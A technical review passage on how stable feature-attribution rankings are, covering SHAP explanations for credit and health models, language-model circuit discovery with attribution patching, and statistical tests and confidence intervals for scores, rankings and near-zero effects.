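With 100 background rows and a fixed model, the share of comparisons above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The rankings changed much more. These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows:

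| Dataset | Top three differ (run pairs) | Leading feature differs (run pairs) | Leading feature varies across the five runs (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the runs differ mostly in which features rank second and third, so a lender who reports only the main reason would usually give the same one after a rerun. On Give Me Some Credit, two thirds of borrowers would get a different main reason in at least one of the five runs. Compressing the training data into 100 representative rows lowered the share of run pairs with different top features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but raised it slightly on the two smaller datasets.

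Small changes in scores can reorder features whose scores are nearly tied. Suppose ten features' scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.005. Two runs are then typically about 0.022 apart in Euclidean distance, far below the threshold. But if two features' targets differ by 0.005, a run puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two runs order them differently 36% of the time. Hwang and colleagues found small average scores for several of the features that changed most, which fits this explanation. However, they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features for each person.

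Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn the comparison of gap and noise into a measure. They rerun an explainer 50 times and check how little the score distributions of two features overlap. For bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that are Δ apart, the separation is

$$d=2-\frac{1}{\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)}$$

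where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The result is 0 for identical distributions and close to 1 for distributions that barely overlap. Their experiments require at least 0.9 before they treat an order as reliable, which takes a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. With a gap that wide, a single run reverses the two features about 3% of the time.

Conti and colleagues tested SHAP on four datasets. On two of them, including one on diabetes, the scores were practically identical across reruns. On the other two, the score distributions overlapped mainly among the less important features. These results look much more stable than those in the table, where 30% of top threes changed, but they reflect a different source of noise. Conti and colleagues used the same background data throughout, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new rows for every run. An auditor who reruns an explainer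 with fixed background data can easily miss the larger source of noise.

Sampling coalitions can by itself make explanations unstable. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one case with identical settings and a sampling budget of 200. Only 74% of the features that had a non-zero score in at least one run had one in all 20. For more than a quarter of inputs, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm the top-ranked feature at the 5% significance level.

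### Confident predictions and one refused applicant

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) than for confident ones (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1). But on Give Me Some Credit, the confident predictions sometimes had the less stable explanations. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so a confident prediction there often means a low predicted risk. The attribution scores for such predictions may be small and close together, which could make the explanations less stable, though the comparison does not establish this as the cause.

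The refused German applicant whose top three reasons changed completely between two runs is another confident case. The FT-Transformer gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. The appendix of the study includes a sample report on the five runs:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
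| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

The report defines a "stable core" as the features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs, and this applicant has no such features. The top three also differed in all ten pairs of runs. The ranking reference model produces at least this much average disagreement only 0.2% of the time.

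This applicant is an extreme case, however, so the example shows what can happen to one applicant but gives little evidence of how often it happens. The median German Credit applicant has a stable core of three features, and the reference model produces at least that much disagreement 68% of the time.

Five runs are also too few to describe one person's explanation precisely. Existing credit lines reached the top three in one run out of five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. Under the four-out-of-five rule, a feature that makes the top three in 60% of all possible reruns still has a one in three chance of joining the stable core. Hwang and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration and don't claim it is a validated safety threshold.

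### More background rows and more features

The study also varied the number of background rows, up to 1,600. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs whose top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Explaining one borrower with 1,024 coalitions takes about 1.6 million model calls with 1,600 rows, compared with about 100,000 with 100 rows. In some cases the share did not fall steadily, so adding rows once does not guarantee a more stable ranking.

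On Diabetes, the disagreement rounded to zero once the explainer used all 313 training rows, because it then covered every row and every coalition and nothing random remained. On German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9–13% of run pairs for the two neural networks with all 790 training rows, because the explainer sampled the coalitions.

Very small backgrounds can also change the magnitudes. With 25 rows, up to 32% of comparisons on ACS Income exceeded the Euclidean threshold. With 100 rows or more, the rate never exceeded about 0.2% in any configuration of the sweep, which covered the two neural networks.

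A further test used a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features. Each explanation gave non-zero scores to only ten features, the SHAP library's default limit. Two runs typically shared only about five of these features. The top three features differed in 78–84% of run pairs, and the top feature differed in 34–38%. The experiment does not show how much of this variation came from the number of features, because the data and the patients were different too.

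### Agreement without accuracy

When Hwang and colleagues used K-means clustering to replace the background rows with cluster centres, the explanations barely changed between runs.

To check whether those explanations were accurate, the researchers compared them with explanations that used the full training set as the background. On Give Me Some Credit, that reference also covers all 1,024 coalitions, so it contains no sampling noise. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons when the explainer used the K-means background, 16% when it used the compressed background, and 6% when it used 100 random rows. The K-means explainer had the best agreement between reruns, so an auditor who chose on that basis would have picked the one furthest from the reference.

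Across the five model types, the average Euclidean distance from the reference was 0.026 to 0.051 for K-means and 0.006 to 0.010 for random rows. All of these averages are below the threshold, so the Euclidean exceedance rate would again not show the difference between K-means and random rows.

The results are less reliable for the neural networks than for the tree models. The researchers ran some of the sampled and full-background explanations separately, and the scores implied different model outputs for the same person, by as much as 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Part of the distance from the reference may therefore come from a difference between the models. The tree models' outputs matched to within rounding error.

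K-means compression changes what the scores estimate, so they are wrong only if the auditor presents them as relative to the full training data. More generally, Conti and colleagues note that an explainer would get a perfect score on their own stability measure if it returned the same arbitrary set of distinct numbers every time, even though those numbers would have nothing to do with the model.

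### Rerunning the explainer or retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, but caused less on the two large ones. A likely reason is that a model trained on 36,000 rows varies less from seed to seed than one trained on a few hundred, while the explainer uses 100 background rows in both cases. The researchers did not formally split the variance between the two sources, and a different background size could change which one causes more disagreement.

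Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found the same pattern on another small dataset, on breast cancer. They ranked 30 features by mean absolute SHAP score and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. When they kept one neural network fixed and redrew the background sample, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

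The 87% probably overstates the effect of retraining, because each network also had its own training-test split. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the test set in a similar experiment with boosted trees, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. Their rankings also average over many cases, which removes some of the explainer noise that would affect a single person's explanation.

One simulation of 10,000 loan applications used 25 boosted-tree models trained on eight features, five of which were correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the lender used. Salary and bonus swapped places most often. Rankings flip when features are both correlated and similarly important, because retrained models can then divide importance between them differently. Correlation alone is not enough. In data from the lender Lending Club,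 a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and neither this pair nor any other correlated pair was unstable.

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on credit-card data from Taiwan, changing only the seed. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. An indicator for using revolving credit in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was still 0.9775 because it covers all 79 features, and the many that were always near the top or bottom outweighed the unstable ones in the middle.

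Different measures of agreement can rank the stability of models differently. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained models that predict how medical supplies are transported. Logistic regression was the most stable over the whole ranking of 47 features, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles were the most stable for the top five features, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76. One neural network had an index of only 0.38, which means two runs shared roughly three of the five features. These figures include explainer noise as well as the effect of retraining, because each run sampled only 400 coalitions for each of 100 shipments and built a new background from its own training data.

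Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, refit a model on many resampled versions of the data and combine the results into one robust score per feature:

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

P₀ is the share of refits in which feature j gets a total score of zero, m is the median of its non-zero totals, and s is the standard deviation of its totals. The formula gives higher values to features whose totals are large and vary little between refits. A feature with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 10, while one with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 8. An auditor therefore can't read the result as the size of a feature's effect.

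Xiang and colleagues' examples show how much explanations can change when the data do. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, three splits into training and test data gave three different sets of top genes, although every model classified its test patients perfectly. In a simulation with 1,000 features, ten of them informative, a single model gave the most informative feature a SHAP score of zero, but the same feature came first over 1,000 refits. Xiang and colleagues treat the zero as a failure of the single run, which it is for a researcher looking for informative features. For an auditor of that particular model, however, the zero may well be correct, because a feature that a tree ensemble never uses should get a score of exactly zero.

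## How much attributions to a language model's components change between samples

Scores from activation patching, the basic method of scoring a language model's internal components, vary between samples because the prompts differ. Once the prompts are fixed, the method involves no random draws.

Suppose a prompt reads "When Ana and Ben left the shop, Ben gave a bag to", which the model should complete with "Ana". In an altered prompt, Carl gives the bag, so the sentence no longer favours Ana over Ben. A researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the first with one component's activity replaced by its value from the altered prompt. If the model's score for "Ana" minus its score for "Ben" falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the component's effect is −0.8. With M for this output measure, a for the component's activity on the first prompt and a′ for its activity on the altered one, the exact effect is

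$$\Delta=M(a')-M(a)$$

Researchers often score the connections between components instead of the components themselves. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections in the usual breakdown, so exact scores for 1,000 prompts take more than 32 million model runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one gradient computation per prompt. It multiplies the change in activity by the gradient:

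$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an input. The program then averages each connection's scores over all prompts and keeps the connections with the largest absolute averages as the circuit. It usually also removes connections that are no longer linked to the rest of the circuit.

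### Spread between prompts and error in the average

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on two tasks, the name task above (indirect object identification, or IOI) and Greater-Than, which asks for the end year of an event that began in a given year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP scores varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

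Méloux and colleagues conclude that it is hard to find a stable circuit from a finite sample. The difficulty depends on the number of prompts. If an effect's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 3% of the mean. With 100 prompts, it is 10%. So an effect that varies greatly between prompts can still have a precisely known average if there are enough prompts.

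As with background rows, an auditor should still report the spread next to the average, which may describe no individual prompt.

### From small errors to different circuits

To measure how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. They added a third task, subject-verb agreement. For each model and task, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections at an index of 0.56, and about 88% at 0.79.

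| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

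The circuit in the last row has only one connection, so its perfect agreement is less impressive than it would be for a larger circuit. The averages over the five rows with all three figures are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

Near-ties make circuits unstable, just as they do feature rankings. Suppose a circuit is limited to the 30 connections with the largest effects. Twenty have clearly larger effects than the rest, and the next 20 have almost equal effects, so the sample of prompts determines more or less at random which ten of them are included. Two samples will have about five of those ten in common. The two circuits then share 25 connections out of 35, for a Jaccard index of 0.71, even if every score is accurate to within a few per cent. Removing disconnected parts can add to the difference, because a connection missing from one circuit can leave others disconnected, and they are then removed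 too.

An auditor can check whether the connections that appear in the circuit for some samples but not others all score close to the cut-off. If they do, the circuit has a stable core, and only the selection of borderline connections is arbitrary. A claim about a connection far above the cut-off may then be sound even if the circuit as a whole has a low Jaccard index.

### Repeated prompts in a bootstrap

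A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. For an average score, these repeats make two bootstrap averages differ by about as much as averages from two fresh datasets of the same size, so the low overlap is not an artifact of the repeats.

When two connections have exactly equal average effects in the population, the bootstrap even makes circuits look too stable. Two fresh datasets put the connections in opposite orders half the time, but two bootstrap datasets do so only about a third of the time, because both tend to repeat the order in the original dataset. However, each bootstrap average is about as far from the population average as one from a fresh dataset half the size, so a circuit from a single bootstrap dataset is a poorer estimate than the circuit from the original data.

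So repeats alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.75. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism survives changes in the prompts. However, the datasets also seem to differ. On the IOI task, Llama's bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Differences in the number or difficulty of the prompts could have caused both the higher error and the lower overlap.

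### Settings that replace most of the circuit

Méloux and colleagues also varied the method's settings while keeping the data fixed. For Llama Instruct, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with the median circuit among them. On Greater-Than, one configuration used the median score over prompts instead of the sum, and took replacement activity from the altered prompt instead of an average over prompts. Its circuit had 10 connections and the median circuit had 28. The two shared three connections, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet the first circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, and the median circuit on 19%.

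On IOI, the circuit found by a version of EAP that uses the gradient at only the two end points shared one connection with the median circuit. Both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts, so neither circuit explains much of the model's behaviour. Overlap was higher on the agreement task, where it never fell below 0.53.

A low Jaccard index can also come from a difference in circuit size. For the base Llama model, the two-point version found an IOI circuit with 448 connections, while the median circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, or about 7/448, which implies that the larger circuit contained all seven connections.

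The source of the replacement activity, like a baseline, helps define what is being estimated, so much of this variation is not sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues also altered prompts by adding random noise to the model's input. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a middle strength.

Across 330 GPT-2 circuits for the Greater-Than task, found with many combinations of data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared at all. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of circuits and a handful in more than 80%, with the most frequent in 91.5%. The handful that appeared in more than 80% are better evidence for a safety claim than any single circuit.

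### A score that follows the activity

Part of the instability may come from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose a replacement called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Both methods move the input from the altered prompt to the original one in K equal steps. With aₖ for the activity after k steps and gₖ for the gradient there, the scores are

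$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activity moves in that step. The difference matters when the activity moves most in a stretch where the output doesn't respond to it. In the paper's example, two branches of a network add 2/3 and 1 to the output. CEAP converges to these numbers as the steps get smaller. EAP-IG gives 10/9 and 1 (the paper prints both three times too large), so it ranks the branches in the wrong order.

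Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always orders such additive branches correctly. This does not guarantee steadier circuits on new data, so they tested that on four GPT-2 and Pythia models. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000 per task and compared the resulting circuits. The overlap was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same. CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better, so the gain is mainly in repeatability.

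### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran those comparisons separately for each template, the fixed sentence pattern into which a program inserts names or nouns. They had found that a model can use different connections for different templates of the same task. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in various templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in a Pythia model.

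The overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing can be consistent with this result, because their circuits come from scores averaged over a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over a similar mix of templates can be stable even if no prompt uses the average circuit, but it can change with the mix. For example, if a connection has an effect of 1 in one template and 0 in another, its average effect is 0.5 when the templates are equally common and 0.8 when 80% of prompts use the first. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not show that the average depends on the mix.

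In one test, a circuit from one prompt failed on another. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong form, and the margin was 0.07 for the circuit from that prompt. The circuit from the first prompt gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher than the correct one. The two circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. The difference in template is not the only possible cause of the failure, because the paper's list of templates shows that the first prompt calls for a plural verb and the second for a singular one.

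Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every template. They also tested whether models trained to have few non-zero weights use one circuit for all templates, and found no good evidence that they do. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, templates shared a good part of their circuits but far from all, with an average overlap index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one. Random circuits of the same size, about 5% of the connections, would have had an index of only about 0.03.

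An audit should treat the prompt template as a unit of sampling, because 1,000 prompts from five templates provide a lot of information about those five but little about a sixth. An auditor claiming that a component drives compliance with dangerous requests should report its effect for each template and test the claim on templates that were not used to find the component.

### When a circuit fails on one prompt

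Wu and colleagues consider another kind of variation largely harmless. A common test of a circuit compares the change in output between the altered and original prompts in the circuit, Q_circuit, with the change in the full model, Q_full:

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|$$

U is the size of the gap between the circuit's change in output and the full model's, divided by the size of the full model's change, Q_full. A perfect circuit has a U of 0. On one agreement prompt, U was about 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but around 80 for a larger one. Such extreme values usually occur when Q_full is close to zero. For example, if the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, U is 20. If the changes are 0.80 and 0.60, the gap is still 0.20, but U is only 0.25.

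Another reason prompts with weak effects score badly is that the effect is spread over more connections, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it. This happens because, when the model responds more strongly, the most important connections contribute much more and the others only slightly more.

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. This stops a few tiny denominators from dominating the result, but it also lets errors cancel. A circuit that overshoots by 0.2 on half the prompts and undershoots by 0.2 on the rest gets a perfect pooled value, so an auditor should also report the average absolute gap. Their argument is about this quality measure and isn't a reason to ignore differences in which connections matter.

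### Error that more prompts do not remove

EAP estimates each effect from a gradient, as if the output changed linearly with the activity. Suppose the output is the square of the activity, which rises from 1 to 2. The exact effect is 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so EAP estimates 2. If the same happens on every prompt, the error is a bias that neither more prompts nor a bootstrap will reveal.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates of the effects of a model's components with their exact effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects ran from 7% to 69% of the range of exact effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head (a component that moves information between words) by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead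 of 7th.

Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the output:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}}=\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here δ is the change in activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the squared example, adding the extra term, 1, gives the exact effect, 3. For large changes, the method can split the path into several steps and correct each one.

| Model and task | Uncorrected error | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
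|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction doubled Pythia's error because the change in activity was too large for the curvature at the starting point to give an accurate correction. It barely reduced Gemma's error on factual questions. By Zhang and Wang's count, one step takes twice as many gradient computations per attention head as attribution patching, and five steps take ten times as many.

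For a short list of components, exact measurement may be a better use of computing time than correcting the estimates for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two on Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, correcting 256 neurons in a layer for curvature took about 19 seconds and left a total error of 1.32% of the total effect. Exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds and left an error of 1.29%. A short list can still miss a component that the gradient ranks too low, such as the GPT-2 head it ranked 27th.

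Zhang and colleagues found that errors on single prompts mostly do not cancel in an average. They averaged the scores of attention heads in two Qwen models over 100 groups of prompts. The sum of the remaining errors was 81% to 96% as large as if every error had had the same sign.

They then took 1,600 exact measurements on separate prompts, calculated each measured head's mean error, and added it to that head's average score. This correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% on IOI with one of the models, probably because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large, and errors on those prompts were not typical.

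An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the prompts for exact measurement at random. Suppose a component has an average EAP score of 0.040 over 1,000 prompts. On a random 100 of them, exact measurements are higher than the EAP scores by an average of 0.012, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. The corrected average is 0.052. The correction has a standard error of 0.003, and sampling the 1,000 prompts adds further uncertainty.

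### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits whose contents are guaranteed not to depend on just a few prompts. The method deletes each prompt with a fixed probability p, finds a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A connection enters the certified circuit only if a statistical test shows that a share greater than τ of all possible runs would include it.

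The guarantee covers a limited number of edits, meaning prompts that someone adds, removes or replaces. An edit can affect only runs that keep the edited prompt. A run deletes all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, so r edits can change a connection's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. The connection keeps its majority for up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

edits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives nine edits. Nine edits can lower a share of 90% to no less than 53%.

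The theorem states that the certified decision stays the same, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. For example, a connection whose share falls from 91% to 60% keeps its majority, but a rerun on the edited prompts would leave it out.

The certified IOI circuit matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 58% fewer connections, though it still had about 4,200. The repeated runs need not take much computing time. For an image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one because the program could reuse each image's scores.

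Guarantees against many edits require the program to delete most of the data. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts and a deletion probability of p = 0.99, which gives a guarantee against 50 edits. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none, so the vote depends partly on how the program treats an empty dataset.

A fresh sample of 100 prompts can amount to 100 edits, but the largest reported guarantee covers only 59. The certificate therefore does not show that another team with its own prompts would find the same circuit. It also does not cover errors in the scores, because a connection that EAP-IG scores too high on every prompt will win the vote in nearly every run.

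## Confidence intervals and tests for scores, rankings and absent effects

The simplest 95% interval for a score is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works if the average of many draws follows a bell curve and the standard error accounts for any dependence between the draws.

If there is no formula for the standard error, an auditor can use the bootstrap. The interval covers the middle 95% of the scores from, say, 1,000 redrawn samples. When draws come in groups, such as orders that share a background row, the program has to redraw whole groups. The bootstrap can't detect a rare effect that the original sample missed, because redrawing from a sample of zeros gives only zeros.

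Independent repeats need the fewest assumptions. The auditor runs the whole explainer R times, with new seeds and new background rows, and treats each run's score as one observation. If the scores have a standard deviation s, the interval is

$$\bar\phi\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s. It is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for twenty. If s is 0.02, five runs give an interval of ±0.025 and twenty give ±0.009. The interval is for the average over the runs, so the auditor should report that average instead of the score from one run.

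In 2021, Slack and colleagues published Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, which give a range of plausible scores given the points sampled so far. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists this work alongside bootstrap methods and Covert and Lee's standard errors as ways of making the noise in explanations explicit.

### Many scores at once

If an auditor reports ten independent 95% intervals, the chance that all ten contain their targets is 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of intervals. For ten features, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and makes each interval 43% wider. For thirty features, the multiplier is 3.14. The correction is valid however the errors are correlated, but it can make the intervals wider than necessary when the correlation is strong.

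An auditor who reports whichever feature had the largest estimate needs to correct for that selection, while one who decided beforehand to examine only sex does not. Suppose ten features have the same target and independent errors with a standard error of 0.01. The largest of the ten estimates is on average 0.015 too high, and its ordinary 95% interval misses the target 22% of the time.

### Comparing two features

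Suppose income scores 0.12 and savings score 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.014. That puts income 1.4 standard errors ahead, short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. But explainers often score all features from the same samples, which makes the errors correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

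$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

A correlation of 0.6 between the two scores lowers the standard error of their difference to 0.009, so income is 2.2 standard errors ahead and the order is significant. A correlation of −0.6 raises the standard error to 0.018, and the lead shrinks to 1.1 standard errors. The separate 95% intervals, 0.10 to 0.14 and 0.08 to 0.12, overlap whatever the correlation, so checking for overlap is not a valid test of the order. The auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by subtracting one score from the other within each draw and calculating the standard error of these differences.

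*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) extends such paired comparisons to a whole ranking of features by their average importance over a sample of inputs. In its bike-rental example with 50 observations, the order of working day and month depended on the sample. One ranking appeared in 69% of samples and another in 29%.

Their method tests every pair of features in both directions and corrects for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one plus the number of features that score significantly higher. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number that score significantly lower. Suppose there are four features, where A scores significantly higher than C and D, and B and C each score significantly higher than D. Then A can rank first or second, B first to third, C second or third, and D only fourth. The probability that all four intervals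 contain the true ranks is at least 95%. A lender that wants to report the top two reasons would have three candidates, A, B and C.

Neuhof and Benjamini also show that intervals from simply bootstrapping the ranks fail to cover the true ranks. This is likely because the bootstrap tends to repeat the original order of tied items, as noted earlier for circuits.

### Verifying the top ranks

With ten features, testing every pair in both directions takes 90 tests, and correcting for all of them makes it hard to confirm any order. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker test only the order that the explainer produced.

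Their p-value accounts for the auditor having picked the leading feature after seeing the scores. Suppose the independent scores are 0.12 for income and 0.10 for savings, and all other features score much lower. If income and savings were tied, income would lead by at least 0.02 in 7.9% of runs and by any margin in 50%. The p-value is 0.079/0.5, or 0.16, so the order remains unconfirmed.

The procedure compares the top feature with all those below it, then the second feature with all those below it, and so on until a comparison fails. If it stops after confirming three ranks at the 5% level, the auditor can report those three in order. The chance that the procedure confirms a wrong order is at most 5%. A second version checks only whether the top K features belong in the top K, which suits a lender that lists its reasons without ranking them. Neither version needs a correction for the number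 of features, because a feature must pass all its comparisons, so the result depends on the hardest one.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedures on neural networks for five datasets and explained each of 30 inputs per dataset 50 times. At the 5% level, no input had an error rate above 4%. However, runs that confirm no ranks count as free of error, and runs often confirm few. On the German credit data, the median number of confirmed ranks was one at the 5% level and two at the 20% level.

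The method assumes that the scores' errors are independent. This holds for one sampler in the experiments, which draws separate coalitions for each feature, but not for permutation sampling that scores all features from the same orders. In the earlier three-feature game, features 1 and 2 are tied and their errors are exact opposites. With 100 orders, the check would wrongly rank one above the other in about 19% of runs instead of 5%. A paired comparison avoids this mistake. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a version that allows for correlation but left it out because it relies on a strong assumption that an auditor cannot check.

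### Showing that a feature hardly matters

Suppose the score for sex is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.006. The 95% interval runs from −0.008 to 0.016. It includes zero but also values as high as 0.016, so it does not show that the model ignores sex. Fewer draws would make the interval wider and more likely to include zero.

In equivalence testing, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the tolerance, in either direction, so the researcher needs evidence to conclude that it is smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes this approach for researchers who want to show that two training methods perform equally well. The researcher tests each direction at the 5% level and has to reject the null hypothesis in both, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies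 entirely within the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.006, the 90% interval for sex runs from −0.006 to 0.014, so the test fails. Four times as many draws would halve the standard error to 0.003. If the estimate were still 0.004, the interval would run from −0.001 to 0.009 and the test would pass.

A failed equivalence test does not show that an effect exists, because the sample may have been too small. Knopov and Shvai revisit a comparison in which two training methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a standard accuracy measure. The researcher had run each method only twice, and an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.01 failed. Given how much the runs varied, the test had about a 3% chance of passing with two runs each. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each method, even if the methods were identical.

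An auditor can do a similar calculation before sampling. If the true score is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of at most 0.0034, about a third of the tolerance. If the true score is 0.004, the limit is 0.0024, and meeting it takes twice as many draws.

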